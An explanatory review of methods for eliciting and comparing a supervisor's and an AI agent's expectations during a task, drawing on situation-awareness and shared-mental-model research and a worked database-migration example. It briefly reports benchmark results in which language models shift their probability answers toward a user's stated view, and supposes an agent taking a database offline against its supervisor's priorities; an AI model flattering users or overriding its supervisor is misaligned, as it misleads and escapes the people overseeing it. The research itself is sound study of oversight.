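# Eliciting and comparing what a human and an AI agent each expect to happen next

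## What is compared when a person and an agent each say what they expect?

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It might search the web, edit files, run programs or send messages, and it chooses each step partly based on the result of the last one. Its supervisor is the person who assigns the task and can stop or correct the agent along the way. Both have expectations about how the task will go. The supervisor relies on hers to decide how closely to watch, and the agent's plan reflects its own. If their expectations differ and nobody notices, the supervisor may not be watching when she should step in.

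Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person or an agent to state what they expect or prefer. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have elicited expectations from pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators for decades. Forecasting researchers have developed ways to score probabilities, and newer studies put similar questions to language models. Comparing a person's answers with an agent's draws on all of this work, but it also requires care in identifying what each answer is about.

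Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server by 6 pm. Before the work starts at 3 pm, someone asks the supervisor and the agent, separately, how likely each of three outcomes is. These are invented numbers:

| Outcome | Supervisor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean finish by 6 pm | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Finish by 6 pm, with a service interruption | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No finish by 6 pm | 0.30 | 0.10 |

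The supervisor and the agent both think a clean finish is the most likely result, but the supervisor puts the chance of a missed deadline at 0.30 and the agent puts it at 0.10. That difference would change how a sensible person prepares. The supervisor might ask a colleague to stay late if she thought the chance was 0.30, but not if she thought it was 0.10.

### Outcomes, risks and priorities

The table records beliefs about future states, the ways the task could turn out. A question about risk also covers what could go wrong, what would cause it and how bad it would be. The supervisor and the agent could both give an interruption a probability of 0.10 but have very different interruptions in mind. She might picture customers locked out of their accounts for an hour, while the agent plans for a ten-second restart.

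A person and an agent can also compare what they think the agent should do when goals conflict. Suppose it is 5:40, the copying is running late, and the agent can make the deadline only by taking the database offline. Probabilities can't settle whether it should, because that depends on priorities, but the agent's priorities affect how likely an interruption is. If the supervisor assumes that the agent would miss the deadline rather than cut off customers, her 0.10 for an interruption depends on a guess about its priorities that she may never have checked.

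Different kinds of disagreement should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) separate disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values. They argue that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may need negotiation. If the supervisor and the agent disagree about how fast the network is, someone can run a speed test, but no test will show whether the deadline matters more than uninterrupted service.

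In a supervised task, the supervisor's ranking of priorities normally takes precedence, but only if she has given one. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working alongside a web-browsing agent. Participants said they often didn't state a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent going against it. So a supervisor's silence about a priority is poor evidence that she has none.

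### Whose forecast, and of what?

The supervisor's 0.60 and the agent's 0.85 answer the same question, but they have different ingredients. For the migration to succeed, the network has to hold up and the agent has to do its job. The supervisor's number therefore combines a forecast of the world with a forecast of the agent, and the agent's number combines a forecast of the world with a forecast of itself. People often run these forecasts together:

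- Each party's forecast of the world: will the network stay fast enough, and will some other program lock the tables?
- The supervisor's forecast of the agent: will it ask before it takes the database offline?
- The agent's forecast of itself: will it get through the copying without an error it can't fix?
- The agent's forecast of the supervisor: will she approve the switch, step in early, or be away from her desk at 5:40?

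The gap of 0.25 could come entirely from one of these. For example, both parties may expect the same network speeds, but the supervisor has less confidence in the agent. In that case she should look at the agent's record on similar jobs, and the speed test would not help. Mirsky and colleagues make the related point that any agent that models people should track whose belief it represents, what supports the inference and whether the belief is still current.

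*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US military, makes a similar division. Its committee wants both people and AI systems to maintain up-to-date models of the task environment, their teammates and themselves. Under that scheme, the supervisor should also forecast her own performance, since she may miss the warning at 5:40 if she is tired or overloaded. The committee uses "self-awareness" in AI to mean only that a system tracks its own performance and limits, without implying consciousness. It gives particular weight to people's forecasts of the AI system, such as the supervisor's forecast of the agent. It judges that a human-AI team will outperform people or AI systems working alone only if the people can understand and predict what the AI system does.

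An agent can also forecast what its supervisor will do. Guo and colleagues collected 400 browsing sessions containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions, and trained language models on part of that data to make such forecasts. At each step, the model receives the history so far, the current screen and the agent's proposed next action, and predicts whether the user will intervene. In the migration example, such a model would estimate the chance that the supervisor stops the agent from taking the database offline.

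Another quantity to compare is what each party thinks the other would answer. Communication researchers study this with the coorientation model, which McLeod and Chaffee developed in the early 1970s. As Eveland and Hutchens (2012) describe it in *The Political Coorientation of Young Adults in Voluntary Associations*, a researcher records each person's own view and their guess at the other's view. "Agreement" compares the two people's actual views, "congruency" compares a person's own view with their guess about the other's, and "accuracy", in this literature, compares that guess with the other person's actual view.

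Suppose the supervisor guesses that the agent would say 0.65 for a clean finish. That is close to her own 0.60, so she sees no disagreement worth raising, when in fact the gap is five times as large as she supposes. People do make this kind of mistake about each other. Eveland and Hutchens cite an election study in which people were right about 90% of the time about the vote of someone who shared their preference, and only about 60% of the time when the preferences differed. That is roughly the pattern to expect if people partly assume that others think as they do. (From here on, "accuracy" means being right about what happens, unless the text specifies otherwise.)

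### Mental models and situation awareness

Expectations come partly from a mental model, a lasting understanding of how a task, system or teammate works. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed definitions from engineering and psychology and proposed that mental models are the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its workings and present state, and predict its future states. The supervisor's mental model might include the facts that the largest tables copy last and that this agent retries a failed step several times before reporting a failure.

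Rouse and Morris conceded that their definition did not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general. They also thought that researchers would never be able to observe mental models completely. The term is still used loosely four decades later, and Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) complain in their workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, that researchers use it interchangeably with "folk theories" and "sensemaking". Researchers also study mental models through interviews, drawings, card sorting and prediction tests, which rest on different assumptions and give results that are hard to compare.

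The same proposal gives an example of a faulty mental model. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to tell version-control software which files to leave out. A user who believes a coding agent can't read the files listed there may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. If asked beforehand, that user would have made a confident but wrong prediction about what the agent would do.

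The standard definition of situation awareness, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting their status in the near future. At 4:30 the supervisor sees that 40% of the records have copied since 3 pm (perception), understands that the job is behind schedule (comprehension) and works out that at this rate the copying will end at about 6:45 (projection). An error at one level affects the levels above it, so a progress display that froze at 4 pm would make her projection unreliable even if her arithmetic were correct.

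The National Academies committee describes situation awareness as something people and AI systems keep updating, drawing on mental models that are more general and change less. Two observers with different mental models can therefore read the same display and expect different things. A supervisor who knows that the largest tables come last will expect a finish well after 6:45. Researchers test situation awareness directly, for instance by pausing a simulated task and asking the operator about it.

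Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. They don't need to know all the same things. The supervisor and the agent both need to know whether customers can still log in, but the supervisor doesn't need to know how many records the agent copies per batch. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, make the same point about shared mental models: participants can know different things, and even disagree, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate.

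When Lindley and colleagues say that an agent "understands" something, they also mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, and they make no claim about humanlike comprehension. They distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and observable compatibility of action. The same caution applies to the agent's 0.85. The agent gave that number when asked, and we need experiments to find out whether it matches whatever drives the agent's actions.

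### Projection congruence

Such comparisons try to assess what *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls projection congruence, the degree to which a human and an AI anticipate comparable future trajectories and give similar weight to competing objectives over time. The definition includes weights because two parties can share every fact and still diverge if one tolerates more risk or ranks the goals differently. It includes "over time" because an agent can rewrite its plan midway, and its priorities may shift too.

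Lou and colleagues list several properties of an agent's projections that an evaluator would need to assess: depth (how far ahead the agent looks), breadth (how many alternative courses it considers) and revision frequency (how often it updates). An evaluator can assess the supervisor's projections in the same way, and will probably get different answers. The agent may look as far as 6 pm, while she is thinking about the customers who log in tomorrow morning. It may revise its forecast after every command, while she revises hers when she glances at the screen. If the evaluator compares the two forecasts at 5:15, the result could be an artefact of timing, because the agent's may be fresh and hers half an hour old.

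They also argue that the comparison should use whole distributions of anticipated futures rather than single predicted outcomes. In the migration, both parties would name "clean finish" as the most likely outcome, which looks like perfect agreement. Only when they give all their probabilities does it become clear that one puts the chance of a missed deadline at 0.30 and the other at 0.10.

Lou and colleagues call their paper a commentary, and it contains no experiment or formula. Their open research questions include how to evaluate projection congruence when futures branch and priorities shift, and which metrics could quantify it. The definition doesn't specify how alike two futures must be to count as "comparable", so nobody can yet use it to compute a value for the supervisor and the agent.

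The definition also combines forecasts and priorities, which are different things, under one name. Suppose the agent revises its forecast to match the supervisor's exactly (0.60, 0.10 and 0.30) but would still take the database offline to meet the deadline, while she would not. A single congruence score would average a perfect match on forecasts with a total mismatch on priorities, giving a middling result that describes neither. Measuring the two separately seems better. Lou and colleagues warn that shared awareness can give a supervisor false comfort, and a blended score would make that more likely.

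### Agreeing and being right

The definition of projection congruence does not include what actually happens. Suppose a question has a clear answer, such as which stage of the migration will take longest, and the answer turns out to be rebuilding the indexes (the lookup structures that make searches fast).

| | At least one is right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree** | Both say "rebuilding the indexes" | Both say "copying the records" |
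| **They disagree** | One says "rebuilding the indexes", the other "copying the records" | One says "copying the records", the other "final checks" |

These cells cover five outcomes that Jones and Endsley distinguished in 2002, because either party may be the one who is right. When both give the same wrong answer, Jones and Endsley count this as shared but inaccurate situation awareness. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (2009), a study of military staff in a rescue training exercise, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues count awareness as truly shared only if it is also accurate.

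They illustrate the difference with seven facts that a team ought to know. One person reports seven items, two of them false. Another reports five, one of them false. Four items appear in both reports, but one of them is a shared mistake, so a plain count of overlap gives four and the stricter count gives three. Neither person reports the fifth fact, an omission that can be found only by checking the reports against the true situation, not by comparing them with each other.

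Probabilities are harder to place in the table, because one migration can't prove a forecast of 0.60 or 0.85 wrong. Over many migrations, though, agreement is still distinct from accuracy. If 40% of migrations finish cleanly, a supervisor and an agent who both keep saying 0.85 agree fully but are badly mistaken.

A shared mistake may also be harder to correct than an open disagreement, because disagreement gives someone a reason to check. *When shared cognition leads to closed minds*, a study of 68 teams in a management simulation, examined how similar the members' mental models of timing were. Teams with more similar models did less to learn when those models were inaccurate, but similarity had no significant relation to learning when the models were accurate. The teams were all human, so the result is only suggestive for a person paired with an agent.

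An agent built on a language model may also agree with its supervisor because the supervisor has already given an opinion. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether AI systems game their tasks, includes one in which a user states a belief and then asks for a single probability. The test measures how far the answer moves towards the user's view, as a share of the distance it could have moved. Answers from Fable, Opus 5 and Gemini moved 22–34% of the way towards a sceptical user, but only 1–7% towards a user who believed that the event would happen. DeepSeek's answers moved about half the way in both cases.

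Those were one-off chat replies without tools, and an agent that can inspect a real server might change its answer less. But if the same shift occurred in the migration example, an agent that would have answered 0.85 would answer between 0.56 and 0.66 after hearing the supervisor's doubts. Her own forecast is 0.60, so the gap between them would nearly disappear even though neither had learned anything about the database. Whoever collects the forecasts should therefore get the agent's before it hears hers.

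## How do human factors researchers find out what an operator expects?

The forecasts in the migration example came from one question asked before the work began. By 4:30 those answers are out of date, because the supervisor has watched the job for an hour and a half. Human factors researchers mostly want to know what an operator expects in the middle of a task, and the most tested method is to stop the task without warning and ask. Endsley developed this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s for fighter pilots in simulators.

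### Stopping the task

Long before any simulator session, researchers interview people who know the job, list the operator's goals, and work down to the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, call this goal-directed task analysis and warn that it takes a lot of time. For example, one of the supervisor's goals is to make sure customers can log in. To meet it, she must decide whether to let the agent take the database offline, and she needs information at all three levels of awareness, from the number of records copied to the likely finish time. Researchers then turn each item of information into a question with a checkable answer.

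Endsley's chapter in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) sets out how to run the session:

1. Give participants some practice. Three to five trial stops are usually enough.
2. Freeze the simulation at a random moment, but not in the first three to five minutes, when the operator is still building up a picture. If the stops are predictable, people prepare for them.
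3. Blank the displays and ask a random selection of the questions. Anyone who is unsure should guess.
4. Restart after a fixed time, up to about two minutes, even if some questions remain.
5. Compare the answers with the simulator's record of the moment it froze. An answer is correct if it falls within a tolerance band, such as 10 mph either side of an aircraft's true speed. A blank answer is wrong.

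Researchers choose the questions at random because an operator asked only about whatever mattered most at that moment would learn what to look at when the displays came back. Endsley also suggests collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for every design under test, so one rehearsal of the migration would reveal very little.

### Two projection questions for the migration

Projection questions are awkward to score because the true answer doesn't exist yet when the simulation freezes. Endsley's solution is to have an experienced observer, who can see everything, judge the right answer. Another solution is to check the log later.

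Suppose researchers pause a rehearsal of the migration at 4:30, with 40% of the records copied. They first ask the supervisor, "If nobody intervenes, when will the last record finish copying?" They then let a duplicate of the simulation run without intervention, and it finishes at 7:10 because the largest tables come last. With a tolerance of ten minutes, any answer from 7:00 to 7:20 is correct. A supervisor who extrapolates from the first 40% answers 6:45, which is too early.

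The words "if nobody intervenes" are essential. Without them, she could answer 7:10, then act on her forecast by telling the agent to copy two tables at once, and be marked wrong because her action worked.

The second question is: "Over the next ten minutes, will customers' waiting times rise, stay the same or fall?" It follows the pattern of SACRI, a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms that Collier and Follesø describe in Garland and Endsley's volume. SACRI has 105 questions, which ask about the past, present and near future of 35 plant quantities. If the logged waiting times rose, "rise" is a hit and "stay the same" is a miss. If they didn't change, "rise" is a false alarm and "stay the same" is a correct rejection.

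Over many such questions, let H be the share of real changes that she reports and F the share of steady quantities that she wrongly reports as changing. When H is at least as large as F, the usual formula for the sensitivity score is:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

With H at 0.8 and F at 0.2, A′ is 0.875. A supervisor who reports a change 90% of the time, regardless of what is happening, has H and F both at 0.9. Her A′ is 0.5, which is chance, although she would look excellent if only hits were counted.

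It also seems wise to keep the projection score separate from the others. In a SACRI study with six participants, scores on questions about the future did not correlate significantly with scores on the past or present. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had 12 instructors control simulated traffic and counted the control actions still outstanding at the end. Instructors who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly had fewer actions outstanding, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. The four who did well only on the present averaged 24 outstanding actions, and the two who did well only on the future averaged 8.

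The groups were tiny and each instructor answered only three questions of each kind, so the size of the gap means little. Its direction is plausible, though, because a supervisor can be so absorbed in the progress display that she never thinks ahead to 6 pm, and a combined score would not show this.

### Asking with the displays on

Durso and some of the same colleagues had earlier devised an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), and they tested it on the same instructors. An experimenter phones the controller's desk and asks a question, such as whether two named aircraft will come into conflict. The task continues and the displays stay on, so most answers are right and the main measure is how long the controller takes to answer. The instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and about 4 more to answer.

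SPAM is based on the idea that an operator doesn't have to memorise what she can find at a glance, so knowing where to look should count as awareness. The supervisor could check the progress display before forecasting the finish time. A slow answer would suggest that she hadn't thought about it until asked.

Researchers can also ask operators how aware they feel. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had to give. The standard score adds understanding and available attention, then subtracts demand. SART takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the task, but a supervisor who has missed a warning without knowing it may rate herself highly. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, most studies that compared SART with direct questions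 found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. More basically, a rating doesn't show what the person expects, so researchers can't compare it with an agent's forecast.

The same goes for physiological measures. Eye tracking shows where the supervisor looked, which at best tells us about perception. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity from 29 people and used light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 24, as they worked on computer tasks. An index of engagement from the electrical signals predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers allowed for workload and task performance, but the blood-oxygen measure did not correlate with the scores. An index like that might show that the supervisor has stopped paying attention, but not that she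 expects the copying to end at 6:45.

Festa and colleagues also found that people scored about half as high on SAGAT when they only monitored automation as when they did the tasks themselves. Someone watching an agent migrate a database is also only monitoring, so her expectations may be less accurate than her experience would suggest.

### Do the questions change the answers?

The oldest complaint about SAGAT is that it disturbs what it measures. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a summary for air traffic specialists, attributes the complaint to Sarter and Woods in 1995. Endsley responded with an experiment in which six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew the simulation would not stop. In another third, they expected that it might stop, but it never did. In the rest, it stopped for two minutes. Kills and losses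 did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

This is decent evidence that stops don't ruin performance, though a study of six pilots could easily have missed a moderate effect. In her later meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from SAGAT found any, whereas 6 of the 15 that used SPAM found worse performance or higher workload. So SPAM may be more disruptive even though it doesn't freeze the task, possibly because the operator has to answer while still working.

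However, probing may change an operator's awareness even if it doesn't change her performance. If a researcher asks the supervisor whether the agent will take the database offline, the supervisor learns from the question that it might. Mixing in other questions weakens the hint but doesn't remove it, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* says that researchers still need to establish whether probing alters awareness. Researchers could save the most suggestive questions for the final stop, but then they would never learn what she expected earlier.

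The supervisor also has to answer from memory, because the displays are blank. Endsley found that people could still report on the situation five or six minutes into a freeze, which addresses forgetting during the stop, but good operators don't memorise everything in the first place. The air traffic summary cites an experiment in which controllers recalled twice as much about aircraft that needed a lot of their attention as about the rest, and argues that forgetting the easy ones may be a sign of skill. Relying on memory is less of a problem for projection questions, since no display shows the future, but the supervisor still needs to remember the current figures to project from them.

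### What the validity studies found

The main evidence for direct questions is Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. SAGAT detected the differences in awareness that researchers expected, such as between two display designs, in about 86% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies.

Her figures for predicting performance are much less reliable. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that she averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or close to it. She reasoned, correctly, that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but she used significance to decide which ones were relevant, which inflates the average. When Bakdash and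 colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of her papers, the mean fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

She had also given a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations was significant. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each of the three has about a 41% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Most papers would therefore get full marks even if the true relationship were fairly modest.

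*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (2022), a larger analysis by much the same team (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues), covered 678 effects from 77 papers. It found a mean correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive link.

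A weak correlation between awareness and performance matters less to someone who only wants to know what a supervisor expects. It counts against the claim that better awareness will bring better results, and Bakdash and colleagues suggest revising the major theories for that reason. But a supervisor can foresee the late finish perfectly and be unable to prevent it. Her SAGAT answers would then accurately record her expectations, even though her score would be a poor predictor of performance.

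The more serious gap is in the evidence for the measures themselves. *Measuring Situation Awareness* identified 38 tools and found little evidence of validity or reliability for most of them. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but notes that the evidence for its validity comes from reviews by its inventor, though these cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. There is little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. In one study of nursing students, a standard measure of the questions' internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

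### Scoring two people together

To measure shared awareness, researchers freeze the simulation for everyone at once, forbid talking and ask each person the same questions. The shared score should include only questions that both people need to be able to answer. The National Academies committee uses a separate term, team situation awareness, for whether each member knows what their own job requires. If the agent has found a locked table and the supervisor needs to know about it but doesn't, the team falls short on team situation awareness, even if the two agree on everything else.

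Imagine that the supervisor and the agent answer 50 questions over several rehearsals, each with three options, and that each of them gets 40 right:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | 37 | 3 |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 3 | 7 (6 with the same wrong answer) |

They give the same answer to 43 of the 50 questions, so simple agreement is 86%. On six of those 43, they are both wrong. Accurate shared awareness, the stricter measure that Saner and colleagues prefer, counts only the other 37, which gives 74%.

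Six is many more than we would expect if their errors were unrelated. In that case, both would be wrong on about two of the 50 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 50) and would pick the same wrong option on about one. This suggests a common cause, perhaps a progress display that both relied on after it had stopped updating. A few misleading questions could also explain it, so it is worth reading the questions before concluding that the display was the cause.

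For numerical answers, researchers need one tolerance for accuracy and another for agreement, and should choose both before seeing any answers. With the true finish time of 7:10 and the ten-minute tolerance for accuracy, if the supervisor says 7:02 and the agent says 7:18, both are right but their answers are 16 minutes apart. If the supervisor says 6:58 and the agent says 7:01, their answers are three minutes apart but only the agent is right.

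### When one respondent is an AI agent

An agent built on a language model works largely from a text record of its instructions, its earlier steps and their results. An evaluator can save that record at 4:30, load it into a second instance of the same model and ask that instance when the copying will finish. The original agent never receives the question, so its work isn't interrupted or influenced. The evaluator can use a new instance for each question, so that one question doesn't affect the answer to the next. The evaluator can also ask 20 new instances the same question to see how much the answers vary, which wouldn't work with the supervisor because she would remember the question.

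Blanking the displays makes the comparison less even, though, because she has to rely on memory while the copy still has the whole record. She should keep her displays while she answers if the aim is to learn what each could work out from the available information. The screens should go blank if the evaluator wants to know what she would expect after looking away, but the evaluator should then accept that the agent has no equivalent condition unless someone removes part of its record.

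The evaluator should also switch off the copy's tools or give it a duplicate server. If the copy can still run commands, it may check the server before answering, which makes the test more like SPAM. It may even change the real database, because duplicating the agent doesn't duplicate the server. Response time, SPAM's main measure, is of little use here because it depends on the agent's hardware and the length of its answer.

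In a live migration, an evaluator can pause the agent between steps while the supervisor answers, but customers keep logging in and the network keeps changing. The evaluator can freeze everything only in a rehearsal. In both cases, the evaluator should save the agent's record when the supervisor gets her questions, or the two forecasts will be based on different information.

Asking the operator or the agent about the finish time may produce a forecast that didn't exist before the question. Researchers can check this with the agent, because the original is still running and hasn't been asked anything. If the copy forecasts 7:10 and the original reports at 4:50 that everything is on schedule for 6 pm, the agent was able to make the forecast but wasn't using it.

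## How is the similarity of two mental models measured?

A researcher using SAGAT could freeze the migration at 4:30 and ask the supervisor what she expects to happen next. Her answers wouldn't show what she would expect if the network failed at 5 pm, because nobody has put her in that situation. Her mental model would produce that expectation, so a researcher who could compare her model with the agent's might find a disagreement before any event exposed it.

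Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, criticize researchers who measure situation awareness but claim to have measured the mental model behind it. For example, asking a pilot and copilot what air traffic control will say next tests their knowledge of procedure, but a wrong answer might only mean that one of them wasn't listening.

### From ratings to a network

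DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, separate three choices that researchers make: how to draw out the content of each person's model, how to represent its structure, and how to combine the individual models into one figure for the team. There are four common ways to draw out the content:

- Similarity ratings: the person rates how closely related each pair of concepts is.
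- Concept maps: the person arranges actions or concepts in a layout, often in the order they would happen.
- Card sorts: the person puts cards naming the concepts into piles that belong together.
- Rating scales: the person says how far they agree with statements such as "the agent asks before it takes the database offline".

In all four, the researcher supplies the concepts. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore measure only what they think to ask about. Researchers can instead let people describe the task in their own words and then analyse the content, which takes more work but may reveal a concept that nobody had listed.

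A mental model's structure is how its concepts are related. Rating scales don't capture it, because they record each belief separately. Similarity ratings cover every pair of concepts, so a program called Pathfinder can turn them into a network. In its usual setting, Pathfinder drops the direct link between two concepts if an indirect route connects them and every link in that route is stronger than the direct one.

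Suppose the supervisor and the agent rate four migration steps from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related):

| Pair of steps | Supervisor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the records, rebuilding the indexes | 6 | 6 |
| Copying the records, taking the database offline | 2 | 6 |
| Copying the records, final checks | 3 | 3 |
| Rebuilding the indexes, taking the database offline | 2 | 2 |
| Rebuilding the indexes, final checks | 5 | 5 |
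| Taking the database offline, final checks | 6 | 2 |

Both rate copying and final checks at 3, but the route through rebuilding the indexes has links of 6 and 5, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. In the end each network has three links:

- Supervisor: copying – rebuilding – final checks – offline
- Agent: offline – copying – rebuilding – final checks

Together, the two networks contain four different links, two of which appear in both, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Pathfinder's own index, C, compares each step's neighbours in the two networks. The share of neighbours in common is 1/2 for copying, 1 for rebuilding, 0 for taking the database offline and 1/2 for final checks. The average of these shares is also 0.5.

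Other indices give different figures for the same ratings. The supervisor and the agent rated four of the six pairs identically, which is 67% agreement, but the correlation between their ratings, the index that another program, UCINET, uses, is only 0.11. So a similarity score means little unless the researcher also reports how they calculated it. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of the research community than on theory. They complain that studies are difficult to compare, and the choice of index adds to that difficulty.

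Four steps are also too few. Two three-link networks drawn at random would share 1.5 links on average, so sharing two is weak evidence of a common understanding. Ten steps would be better, but each party would have to make 45 ratings, or 190 for twenty steps. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that such methods are least practical in disaster response, military and medical work, where researchers think mental models matter a lot.

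For the supervisor, knowing where the two models differ is more useful than the score. She links taking the database offline with the final checks, perhaps because she thinks of it as a last step once everything has passed. The agent links it with copying, perhaps because copying goes faster when no customers are connected. If so, the agent is likely to take the database offline when the copying runs late, which she doesn't expect. But a rating doesn't give the reason, since "related" could mean close in time, cause and effect, or just that both steps are risky. A concept map with labelled arrows would make the reason clearer, or the researcher could ask.

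### Which methods predict how a team works?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies covering 1,511 groups, or about 5,700 people. They looked at whether teams with more similar models had better "team process", which includes coordination, planning and helping each other out, and whether they performed better. After correction for unreliable measurement, similarity had a mean correlation of 0.22 with process and 0.33 with performance. The results varied by method (the number of studies is in brackets):

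| Method | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| **How researchers drew out the content** | | |
| Similarity ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| **How researchers represented structure** | | |
| Pathfinder network | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| Not at all | 0.05 (9) | 0.32 (9) |

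Every method predicted performance, but only those that capture structure predicted process. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that future studies should capture structure. That seems reasonable if the aim is to learn how two parties will coordinate, but the evidence is limited. The Pathfinder figure for process comes from three studies with 116 groups. For rating scales, the average correlation with process is −0.05, but the true correlations could plausibly range from −0.52 to 0.43. Of the three methods, similarity ratings predicted process best and performance worst.

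The finer comparisons are weaker still. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say that the confidence intervals for the correlation with process don't overlap between similarity ratings and concept maps. But their interval for similarity ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, which is too narrow for an estimate from six studies. A conventional 90% interval, treating all the groups as one sample and leaving out the correction for reliability, runs from about 0.14 to 0.33 for similarity ratings and from 0.05 to 0.27 for maps and card sorts, so the two overlap a lot. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also urge readers not to draw fine-grained conclusions about particular methods.

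The pooled studies measured only similarity, and they were all about human teams. Andrews and colleagues argue that accuracy matters more when one team member is an AI system, because parts of its behaviour are fixed. If the agent always retries a failed step three times before reporting it, the supervisor can't negotiate a different behaviour, so her model should be judged against what the agent actually does.

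### Recording people's reasons action by action

Similarity ratings cover a single moment. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to record what people were thinking at every step of a joint task. They had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, in which a guide sees a route on a map and describes it to a follower, whose map shows only the landmarks. The partners exchanged text messages, and the follower drew the route on screen. In 13 pairs, the guide could watch the drawing as it progressed.

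When the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, the software prompted both partners to say what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and why they were acting as they were. This took 10 to 20 seconds. After the session, the participants reviewed their actions, explained each one aloud and chose labels for it. One label described the team's goal (such as "clear on what to do"), another the partner's understanding and a third the participant's own reason for acting (such as repairing a mistake). They also marked whether the two partners shared the same understanding. The resulting dataset, ALMANAC, has labels for 2,987 actions.

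Labels that people choose after a session may be rationalisations. To check this, Chen and colleagues used a text-similarity score to compare each checkpoint answer with the explanations given after the session. The score was 0.43 with the same person's explanations and 0.33 with other people's explanations from the same stage of the task. However, the labelling screen showed participants their nearest checkpoint answer as a memory aid, so some of the similarity may come from people rereading their own words. This weakens the evidence against rationalisation.

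Pairs in which the guide could see the drawing reported being aligned more often, but their routes were no more accurate (0.65 of the drawing matched the true route, against 0.67 in the other pairs). With 25 pairs, this could be chance, but it's a reason not to treat a feeling of shared understanding as proof of a better result.

Chen and colleagues then tested how well six language models could predict a participant's next label. The table gives the accuracy of the four models that they didn't train on ALMANAC. For comparison, the last column gives the share of the test data that had the commonest label, which is roughly what a model would score by always guessing that label:

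| Label | Followers | Guides | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal | 0.64–0.75 | 0.35–0.56 | 0.57 |
| Partner's understanding | 0.67–0.76 | 0.34–0.58 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Own reason for acting | 0.52–0.60 | 0.23–0.32 | 0.36–0.47 |

The models did somewhat better than this for followers and worse for guides. The comparison is rough, since the last column combines both roles and the most common label may have been different for guides. The models also saw the participant's earlier labels, which an agent in actual use wouldn't have, and could do fairly well by repeating them. Training on ALMANAC raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, to between 0.81 and 0.88 on followers' team goals but didn't help it much with guides.

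The guides' results are more relevant to the migration. Like a guide, the supervisor knows what the result should look like, sends messages and leaves the work to someone else, so most of her reasoning never appears in the record. An agent would probably find it hard to infer her expectations from her messages, so it would do better to ask her.

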